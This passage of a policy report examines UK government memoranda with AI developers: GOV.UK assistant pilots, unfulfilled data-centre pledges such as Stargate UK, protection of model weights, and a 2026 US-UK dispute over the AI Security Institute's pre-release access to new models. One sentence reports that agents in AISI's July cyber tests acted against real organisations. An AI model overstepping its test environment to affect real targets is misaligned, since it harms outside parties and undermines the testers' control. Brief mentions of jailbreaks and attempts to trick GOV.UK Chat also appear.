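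DSIT began looking for companies to build the assistant on 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after Kyle and Amodei signed. Its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) invited developers with their own large language models to a 30-minute webinar six days later. It told AI consultancies, a group that includes Valliance, that the pilot stage was not for them unless they joined another bidder. DSIT said it had already explored the technology through "two-way partnerships with AI vendors". It did not name the vendors, but Anthropic was an obvious candidate because it had just signed a memorandum about online government services.

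The competition came later and was open. DSIT published *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) on 18 August, gave bidders until 12 September and promised to judge them on technical merit. The estimated value was £0, and the dates were 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), the technology trade association techUK told members to expect a year of unpaid work with a "clear pathway to production deployment" and paid contracts for supporting services.

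DSIT marked the tender as particularly suitable for small businesses and charities, which is hard to take seriously because the winner had to supply a year of advanced AI engineering for free. techUK acknowledged that the terms would limit participation. Anthropic could afford the terms and had good reason to accept them, because DSIT hoped to offer the service nationwide in 2026/27 if the pilot succeeded. But other frontier developers could have afforded them too, and had five months between the first notice and the tender to prepare. The memorandum therefore probably gave Anthropic only a modest head start.

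DSIT announced in January 2026 that it had chosen Anthropic. In March 2026, the government's online record of the procurement, also titled *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), still listed only the March and August notices, with no award. The pilot is free but still costs the public money, because GDS has to supply staff. In January, DSIT (2026) also awarded Mthree, a consultancy, a £99,000 contract for two months of engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative". This is probably the same project, although the notice does not mention Anthropic.

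DSIT originally planned a service to help people aged 16 to 34 with education, apprenticeships and careers. By August it had decided that the service would be for people entering or returning to work. Anthropic says the assistant will offer career advice, help users find training and direct them to the right services. Users can control what it remembers or opt out. Anthropic's engineers are to work beside civil servants so that GDS can eventually maintain the system itself, which would reduce the risk of lock-in.

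*Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (PublicTechnology, 2026) reported in January that DSIT expected pilots to begin later in the year. But on 16 March Ian Murray, the digital government minister, told an MP that GDS was already running the pilot and that it would be "concluding soon". The pilot must have been either brief or only a first stage.

The MP had asked how the pilot had affected user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Murray replied that GDS would evaluate the idea afterwards and consider accuracy and value (Parallel Parliament). The government does not appear to have published that evaluation by December 2026, so there is no public evidence that the assistant helped anyone find a job.

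The government has since announced another project for jobseekers, in which the Incubator for AI agreed in November 2026 to send engineers to work with the Liverpool City Region on tools for people aged 16 to 24, starting in January 2027. Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) describes publicly owned tools that will assist human careers advisers, who will make the decisions. This differs from an assistant that deals with the public directly, but it does not mean the GOV.UK pilot failed, and the engineers may well use what GDS learned from it.

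The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK app.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark |
| Questions within its scope that it answered | 88% |
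| App users who found it useful | 73% |
| App users who were satisfied | 64% |
| Average time to answer | 10.7 seconds |
| Attempts to trick it into harmful or inappropriate answers | 508, all unsuccessful |

The accuracy score is the most important of these. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content, so many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones. An incomplete answer can still do harm, for example if it leaves out a condition for claiming a benefit. GDS also reported that GOV.UK Chat did better than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but did not give their scores.

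The approval figures are weaker evidence. The app study's survey had only 45 responses, so 73% is about 33 people, and the result is not clearly better than the "nearly 70%" for the 2023 prototype.

Anthropic was not responsible for all of the improvement in accuracy. The Government Digital Service (GDS) attributed it to its own data scientists as well as to better models, and it had changed supplier along the way. GDS now uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models, and says it designed the system so that it can move to new models. By August 2026, *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), GDS's official guidance, included GOV.UK Chat in its description of the app. GOV.UK Chat is the widest public use of a signatory's model in the GOV.UK projects, but GDS started it well before the memorandum and could replace Claude in it.

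### Google DeepMind's and Cohere's promises

Google DeepMind's most easily checked promise is to establish its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, which Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) announced in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*. Robots there would make and analyse hundreds of materials a day, supervised by human researchers, in a search for better superconductors, batteries, solar cells and computer chips. In March 2026 Narayan still expected the laboratory to open that year, according to Parallel Parliament.

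The promise of priority access to scientific tools is harder to track. Hassabis and colleagues repeated it for the four tools in the memorandum but did not explain how scientists would apply or how long the priority would last. They also wrote that almost 190,000 researchers in Britain had used AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This shows how much demand there could be, but AlphaFold is not one of the four tools, and DeepMind makes AlphaFold's predictions available to scientists everywhere.

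On schools, DeepMind's announcement is more cautious than the memorandum. Where the memorandum has "will seek to develop", Hassabis and colleagues wrote only of "exploring how to tailor" Gemini to England's national curriculum. The evidence they offered comes from other projects:

- In a pilot in Northern Ireland, which has its own curriculum, Gemini saved teachers an average of 10 hours a week. A photo caption in the same announcement has "up to 10 hours", which is a much weaker result.
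- In a randomised trial by Eedi, an education company, pupils who had short AI tutoring sessions under a teacher's supervision were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than pupils with human tutors alone. DeepMind itself called this trial exploratory.

Both results are reasons to build a version for English schools. Neither is evidence that DeepMind has built one.

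The announcement describes Extract, a tool that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data, but does not mention "Gemini for Government", the possible version for departments. According to DeepMind, Extract takes 40 seconds to process a document, compared with up to two hours by hand. That would save a lot of time if councils can rely on the output without checking every line. Extract did not result from the memorandum, because the Incubator for AI was already trialling it with council planners when DeepMind signed.

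In February 2026, Lloyd told the Lords that many of these commitments were at an early stage. That answer was reasonable two months into the term, but it gives little indication of how things stood in December.

Even less is known about Cohere's possible pilots and its promise of models for research fellows. In March 2026 Narayan listed the company among the signatories without mentioning any work with it, but he was answering an MP's question about where the signatories were based, so the omission is weak evidence that no work had taken place. The government was more specific about a fellowship funded by Meta, which had not signed any of the nine memoranda. PublicTechnology reported that Meta gave $1 million for fellows at the Alan Turing Institute to build open-source tools for transport and national security, and named four of the researchers.

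### What notices and disclosures miss

In March 2026 an MP asked for the total value of AI contracts across government since July 2024. Murray gave no total, and his answer in Parallel Parliament directed the MP to two databases of central government contracts above £12,000, one for procurements under the old rules and one for those under the new. Lagonsin mentions a figure of £4 billion for AI contracts across Whitehall, without a breakdown by company.

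Adding up the notices would not give a reliable total for OpenAI or Anthropic either, because departments often buy AI through other companies. DSIT (2026) paid the reseller Softcat £700,000 for six months of AI coding assistants for public-sector programmers. DSIT's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025) covers a £104,000 contract with OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many developers. Neither notice identifies the models. GDS's spending on Claude through Amazon is probably just as hard to find, because it may be part of a larger cloud computing bill.

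Valliance's request to DSIT would also have missed deals made by other public bodies. Stotles' *OpenAI Sector AI Evaluation Pilot*, a listing on a commercial database of public contracts, describes a $7.56 million deal between OpenAI and Jisc, which provides technology to universities and colleges. The listing marks the contract as awarded, but its description says that Jisc was still in advanced negotiations. It does not link the deal to the memorandum.

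The government also has a disclosure scheme called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of some of the algorithms they use. According to the Ministry of Justice's page on Copilot and ChatGPT, the scheme does not require a record for either tool. Even a perfect contract notice would show only what a department bought, not how many of the 2,500 employees use ChatGPT in a normal week or whether it improves their work.

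In the table below, "unconfirmed" means that the company may have delivered but that the statements above do not establish it.

| Promise | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and DSIT: identify uses of AI across government | DSIT reported no trials after seven months; the Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT for 2,500 staff | One ministry bought it; role of the memorandum doubtful |
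| Anthropic and DSIT: explore better online access to services | Unpaid pilot of an assistant for jobseekers, under way in March 2026 | Piloted; no evaluation published, as far as is known |
| DeepMind: automated laboratory | DeepMind and Narayan both gave 2026 as the opening year | Due by the end of the month; opening unconfirmed |
| DeepMind: priority access to four scientific tools | DeepMind repeated the promise without giving terms | Unconfirmed |
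| DeepMind and Google Cloud: explore Gemini for Government | The memorandum; Extract uses Gemini but came earlier | Unconfirmed |
| DeepMind: seek to develop a Gemini for England's curriculum | DeepMind was "exploring" it in December 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Cohere: possible pilots with government teams | Narayan named Cohere as a signatory only | Unconfirmed |
| Cohere: latest models for research fellows | Narayan named Cohere as a signatory only | Unconfirmed |

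## Data centres: what was announced, what was built and how it is protected

OpenAI's memorandum is the only one with a section on infrastructure. Two months after signing it, the company announced a corresponding project, Stargate UK, which was meant to run OpenAI's models on thousands of chips in north-east England. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. By then, nobody had applied to build anything for it at the only site named.

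### Stargate UK

OpenAI had two partners. Nscale, a British start-up that builds and runs data centres, would provide the capacity, and NVIDIA would supply its most advanced chips, known as graphics processing units (GPUs). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), published on 16 September, the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and might take 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying what someone else's plant produces, so OpenAI was considering renting computing power from Nscale and did not promise to build or pay for a data centre. It never disclosed how much it would invest, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

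OpenAI called this "sovereign capacity" and suggested using it for public services, finance, research and national security, where customers may need their data to stay in the UK. The machines would have been in Britain, but OpenAI, an American company, would still have owned the models.

The only site OpenAI named was Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the park had about 35 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity, with no planning applications or construction under way for more. The first phase of 8,000 GPUs might still have fitted into the existing buildings, if there was room. At another site, in Essex, Nscale planned 50MW of capacity for 23,040 GPUs, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs would need about 17MW, and the full 31,000 would need about 67MW, nearly twice the park's capacity.

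### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026. It said it was still exploring the project and would go ahead once conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. The government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to the company.

The complaint about energy is plausible. The Next Web reports that industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland. A new data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but getting a grid connection takes three to eight years. Requests for connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, well over twice Britain's peak demand. Data centres accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts of that total.

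But OpenAI could have known about these problems when it announced Stargate UK in September 2025. Electricity was already expensive, and the queue for grid connections had reached 125 gigawatts three months earlier. Energy costs therefore help explain why the project was a poor investment, but they are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI changed its mind in April.

OpenAI did not specify in its statement which regulation it meant, but Computer Weekly and The Next Web took it to mean copyright. The government had wanted to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. It retreated after protests from musicians and publishers, and in March 2026 it put off a decision. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told Computer Weekly that citing regulation was "laughable", since OpenAI would face similar copyright problems elsewhere in Europe. Copyright is also an odd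 obstacle for this project, because OpenAI had described it as a place to run models and had not mentioned training them there. The Next Web argues that having infrastructure in Britain could still expose the company to legal claims.

Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought the stated reasons were real but incomplete. He pointed to OpenAI's expected stock market flotation, the fragile supply of advanced chips and doubts about how soon AI would make money. He also suggested OpenAI might be pressing ministers for more support. McCluggage had no inside knowledge of the decision, but his account fits the timing better than the stated reasons alone. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and companies preparing to sell shares tend to avoid open-ended commitments. Construction of its American data centres continued.

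In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). The report suggests that the plan was at a very early stage when ministers were celebrating it, although a company that might rent computing power could reasonably leave inspections until it was ready to sign a contract.

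By October 2026, news reports had begun to treat the pause as permanent. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) states that OpenAI "withdrew" from the partnership. OpenAI had called it only a pause, but there is no public sign that work has resumed.

### Microsoft and the Loughton site

Microsoft went further than OpenAI, agreeing in 2025 to lease computing capacity at Nscale's site in Loughton, Essex. Starmer called the site the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre. Nscale expected the GPUs to arrive in the first quarter of 2027.

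Microsoft confirmed on 19 October 2026 that it had pulled out. British media reported that grid officials had told Nscale the site would not get power until the 2030s. An Nscale spokesperson said the company remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power. Stan's article also repeats an earlier Guardian finding that the site intended for a supercomputer, apparently Loughton, was a scaffolding yard with no evidence of construction. Loughton was not part of Stargate UK.

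Microsoft had no memorandum with DSIT, but it had plenty of money and a firmer agreement than OpenAI's, and its project still failed. More exact wording in OpenAI's memorandum would therefore probably not have got Stargate UK built, because it could not have produced a grid connection or cheaper electricity.

In the filing for its stock market flotation, Nscale named Microsoft and Anthropic as the main customers behind much of its committed revenue. Nscale also has projects in Norway and the United States, so this is not evidence that Anthropic is renting chips in Britain.

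### AI Growth Zones in practice

The government's main answer to the grid problem is the AI Growth Zone. In a November 2025 policy paper, it set out plans to remove speculative projects from the queue for grid connections and reserve the freed capacity for the zones and other strategic projects. It also planned to work with the energy regulator, Ofgem, on letting developers build their own high-voltage lines. These measures would do more to reduce delays than to lower the price of power.

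By January 2026 the government had designated five zones and reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, which calls the results so far mixed. When the government announced the North East zone, which includes Cobalt Park, it said the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT, replying to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, described this figure as an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money, and the figure was in effect DSIT's estimate of what it would cost to fill the zone with data centres.

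EuropeanPowell, who advised on the group's report, says that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the zone existed, and that developers had planned no others. These are probably the buildings of the campus that Blackstone, an American investment firm, had proposed near Blyth, which would explain why Cobalt Park had no applications of its own. If so, the zone's most solid project predates both the zone and OpenAI's memorandum.

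Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* mainly examines who had a say in the policy. The government held no national public consultation on the zones, and businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Residents who live near the sites and share the grid with them had far less access to ministers, although ministers would naturally meet the companies that build data centres.

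Burnham's government has kept the zones and puts more emphasis on local benefits. The Cabinet Office announced in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) that the Scottish zone would support more than 3,400 jobs. In October, Collins (2026) reported in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* that ministers were considering making this investment compulsory as part of an AI "covenant". This would be unusual, because the government has mostly relied on voluntary promises in this field.

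### The Tech Prosperity Deal and the £31 billion

Stargate UK was one of many announcements around Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025. On 18 September the UK and US governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Alongside the deal, American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure.

The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal is also a memorandum of understanding, and is no more binding than DSIT's. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. It also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that neither government has to change particular laws or policies, and discusses the companies' pledges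 separately.

On 15 December 2025, officials confirmed that the United States had suspended the technology deal, four days after DeepMind's memorandum had declared support for the deal's goals. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) attributes the decision to American concerns about digital regulation and food standards. British officials said the Americans had pressed for concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The United States could suspend the deal without breaking it because the text tied it to progress on trade.

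Talks resumed in February 2026, but the two sides still could not agree on online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. In August Trump's administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs over such taxes was "not a bluff". Burnham's government then signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would replace the tax only once a global arrangement existed. In late October she described the deal's revival as partial.

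The suspension does not seem to have caused the trouble at Cobalt Park or Loughton. OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation, and Nscale blamed the grid.

TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* attributes £22 billion of the £31 billion to Microsoft and £5 billion to Google, which leaves £4 billion for all other companies. Yet NVIDIA (2025) announced that it and its partners, including Nscale, would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with up to 120,000 GPUs. The NVIDIA figure must either overlap with the others or fall partly outside the total, so adding up the press releases could count some of the money twice.

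Not all of the pledged money was for new data centres. Microsoft said at the time that about half of its figure was capital spending and the rest was the cost of running its British business. Google announced its pledge as it opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, that it had started building before Labour took office.

| Announcement | What it promised | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
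| Stargate UK | OpenAI to explore renting up to 8,000 GPUs, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused in April 2026; no known construction |
| Nscale's Loughton site | 50MW and 23,040 GPUs for Microsoft in early 2027 | Microsoft left; grid power reportedly unavailable until the 2030s |
| North East AI Growth Zone | Up to £20 billion | DSIT's estimate of the investment needed, with no money committed |
| Microsoft's pledge | £22 billion | Microsoft left one site; total spent unconfirmed |
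| Google's pledge | £5 billion | One data centre opened, begun before the pledge; total spent unconfirmed |
| NVIDIA and partners | Up to £11 billion and 120,000 GPUs | Overlaps with other pledges; total spent unconfirmed |
| Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone | £300 million and more than 3,400 jobs | Announced in August 2026; too early to judge |

### What a memorandum can take credit for

OpenAI wrote that Stargate UK "follows" its memorandum with the government. The project did come later, and the memorandum envisaged OpenAI exploring a role in the Growth Zones. But OpenAI also described the project as part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure, and the state visit gave every company a reason to announce something that week.

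The other pledges suggest that companies did not need a memorandum to pledge investment. Microsoft and Google accounted for 87% of the £31 billion. Microsoft signed none of the nine memoranda, and Google signed one three months after its pledge. NVIDIA already had two when the pledges were made, and its announcement refers to a collaboration that Starmer and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had unveiled in June. But those memoranda cover skills and telecoms research, and neither includes a data centre.

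Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'*, a hostile opinion piece, argues that politicians like memoranda because they can make important-sounding announcements without the difficult work of procurement and delivery. Stargate UK fits this description well. The memorandum asked OpenAI to explore, and OpenAI announced that it would, so both sides arguably did everything the text required without installing any chips.

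The memorandum may have helped by introducing OpenAI's staff to the officials who were choosing the zones. If minutes showed that DSIT had steered the company towards Tyneside, the memorandum would be partly responsible for the plan, but still only slightly responsible for the pause, because DSIT had no promise of investment to enforce.

### Protecting models in Britain

If Stargate UK had gone ahead, Nscale's buildings would have held copies of the weights of OpenAI's models. A company can encrypt the copies it stores, but it has to decrypt them to use them. A spy could break into the servers remotely, bribe an engineer or tamper with equipment before delivery. The risk exists even without new data centres, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a researcher's login could be as useful to a thief as physical access.

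Most of what the British state offers against this is free advice, which operators have no legal duty to follow. In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development with its American counterpart and agencies from other countries. The guidelines warn that an attacker can copy a model by stealing its weights or by querying it many times and imitating its answers. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, advises on buildings and staff. The two bodies' joint guidance on data centres covers risks such as foreign ownership, halls that several customers share, and "meet-me rooms", where different companies' networks connect.

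DSIT published its code of practice on the cyber security of AI on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the Anthropic memorandum. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical standard on it. The code is voluntary, although its main provisions use the word "shall". Developers who follow it must protect confidential weights in a "proportionate" way, which leaves a lot to their judgement, since defences that would stop an ordinary criminal may not stop a foreign intelligence agency.

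In September 2024, Kyle designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that energy and water also have. A team of officials monitors threats to them, and operators get priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre in an emergency. The designation itself imposes no legal duties. It covers data centres as a sector, so an operator doesn't need a memorandum to benefit, but an AI developer's offices don't qualify just because valuable models are on its computers.

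The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, goes further. As introduced, it would require data centres of at least 1MW to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with an initial report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. The threshold is 10MW for a data centre that serves only its owner. Cobalt Park's existing capacity and the Loughton plan are both well above these thresholds. Even after Royal Assent, many of the duties would apply only once ministers brought them into force through regulations.

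Even then, the duties would fall mainly on whoever runs the data centre. Nscale might control the doors, power and cooling while OpenAI controlled the software and passwords, so someone with a stolen OpenAI password would not need to get past Nscale's physical security. The bill as introduced has no separate category for frontier AI developers.

Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 has required anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields to notify the government first, and ministers can block the purchase or attach conditions. The original list of 17 fields included AI only when used to identify or track people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models may or may not fall within that definition. Ministers can also examine deals that did not require notification, including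 purchases of assets such as software and trade secrets, so they could probably intervene if a company tried to sell its model weights to a hostile buyer. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before these rules applied.

The criminal law is more relevant to theft than screening, which a thief would bypass. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who steals a trade secret for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years, and weights that a company keeps confidential would very probably count as a trade secret. The threat of prosecution may deter an employee in London, but it is less likely to deter a hacker working for a foreign government abroad, and a prosecution cannot retrieve a copy that has already left the country.

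| Measure | Whom it covers | Binding? | Bearing on stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies' guidance | Any developer or operator | No | Direct advice |
| AI cyber security code, 2025 | Mainly developers and operators of AI systems | No | "Proportionate" protection for confidential weights |
| Critical infrastructure status | Data centres | Imposes no duties | Threat monitoring and help in an emergency |
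| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Data centres above set sizes, among others | Yes, once in force | Indirect, through the security of the site |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Buyers of companies and assets | Yes | Covers sales, not theft |
| National Security Act 2023 | Anyone acting for a foreign power | Yes | Punishes theft after the event |

None of these measures depends on a memorandum. Microsoft can use the same guidance as OpenAI and gets the same benefits from a data centre's special status. The Tech Prosperity Deal adds little. Apart from a vague line on secure AI infrastructure, the White House text only provides for the two governments to share advice on research security with universities and industry. There is no public evidence that signing a memorandum has brought any company extra protection.

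Such help could exist without any public record. If the National Cyber Security Centre warned Google DeepMind that a particular group was trying to enter its network, publishing the warning would show the attackers that Britain had detected them, and perhaps how. A company would also not want customers and investors to hear about a near miss. A freedom of information request would probably fail because information from the intelligence agencies is exempt.

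There may also have been little to arrange. The security agencies can warn any company they think is in danger, and they would have good reason to warn one with valuable models whether or not it had signed a memorandum with DSIT. OpenAI's British data centre would have given the government and the company the most to discuss, but it has not been built.

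## The 2026 dispute over British access to new American models

AISI's access to unreleased models depends on the American government as well as on the companies that make them. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. The White House reportedly dropped the request within three weeks of the report. This is the closest the memoranda have come to being tested under strain, but the test is imperfect. Of the three frontier companies' memoranda, only Google's promises AISI access, and Google may never have received the request.

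### The June directive

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for government testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the international affairs think tank Chatham House. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that American officials see the models before any other "trusted partner", and that the threshold for including a model is secret. Allies therefore cannot tell from the order which models their own testers may have to wait for.

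Ten days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive, a binding order meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. It required the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two sides had disagreed about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer the next day because it would have struggled to comply otherwise.

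Fable and Mythos are two forms of the same model. According to Anthropic's safety document for the later 5.1 versions, Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards that stop it doing certain dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

The ban lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the directive for both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide from 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 was only partly restored, because Anthropic was still working out with American officials which international partners could have it.

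The directive's wording covered all AISI researchers who were not American citizens. But the ban did no lasting damage to AISI, which by late July was running Mythos 5 in the cyber tests that went wrong. On 3 August Narayan told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that AISI had access before deployment to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States had the same access. He may have been right, but Lutnick had just shown that he could end AISI's access immediately with a letter, whatever Anthropic or Britain wanted.

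The US government also made requests where it had no order in force. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

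### Mythos 5.1 goes only to Americans

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It described Mythos 5.1 in its announcement as "only available to a set of US organisations" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to include more partners, some of them international, as quickly as possible. This explained why British companies would have to wait, but did not make clear whether a government testing body counted as a partner.

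About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Cabinet Office did not deny this, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. TNW also relays the newspaper's claim that no company had ever withheld a major model from AISI before launch. This can only be true of recent practice, because as of April 2024 most large developers had not yet let AISI test anything before release.

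Nobody has established why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The company did not explain its decision to the Financial Times, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that it did not reply to ITPro's inquiry. The best clue is Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government, but Mythos 5 had also gone to American organisations first, and AISI was using it about a month later. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that neither side disclosed whether AISI would get Mythos 5.1 later.

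AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 from the day of its release, as any customer could. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, so AISI would have learned something about Mythos 5.1 too. But Fable refuses many of the tasks AISI uses to measure hacking ability, so testers would have learned more about the safeguards than about what the model could do without them.

The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office stressed that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

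The Astra test makes Anthropic's decision harder to interpret. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1, and rated its cyber capability "critical". If American officials were keeping every dangerous model from foreign testers at the time, AISI should not have been able to test Astra either.

### The request from the White House

Politico offered an explanation on 24 September. According to the summary in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the companies were American and this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to ensure that American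 systems were secure before partners received the models, as Reuters also reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The evidence for the request is good but comes from two unnamed officials. The American official spoke to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic would not comment when Politico asked, nor would OpenAI when Bloomberg did, and neither news organisation got an answer from the White House. No text of the request is public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which models it covered or how the companies responded. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

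The date of the request is also missing. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes an order issued in September that prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, and Politico and Reuters both describe a request, which is weaker than an order. If the White House made the request before the launch, that would explain Anthropic's decision, but then OpenAI must have either ignored the request or finished the American review of Astra in time for AISI to review the model too. If the request came later, Anthropic may have been guessing what Washington wanted. The company had good reason to be careful, because it had lost its newest products for over two weeks in June and was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military supply chain.

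On paper, the White House wanted only to test new models first. Testing second need not do AISI much harm, but it could leave AISI too little time. AISI's findings are most useful while the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. If American officials took the full 30 days in the June order and the company released the model on day 31, AISI would get it at the same time as the public.

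The official reason makes some sense, because a model that finds security flaws quickly is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and a government would like to fix its own first. But this is a stronger argument for delaying a public launch than for keeping a model from an allied government's testers, who study these dangers so that people can prepare for them. AISI's incident in July, when agents in its tests acted against real organisations, could have supported the restriction, but no American official is reported to have cited it. AISI is not the obvious weak point for theft either. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

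### The reversal and the December answer

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that companies could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan confirmed the news on the record the next day. He said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

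He did not give the terms. AISI might now receive models at the same time as American testers, or it might still receive them only after those testers finish, but with some time guaranteed before release. The second arrangement would give the US government most of what it asked for in September, and ministers could still truthfully call it pre-release access.

In the same speech, Narayan set up a task force to protect government systems from attacks using AI, and said that two pilots with frontier models had found more than 1,000 possible weaknesses. If Washington can delay a model's arrival in Britain, it can delay this kind of defensive work as well as AISI's research.

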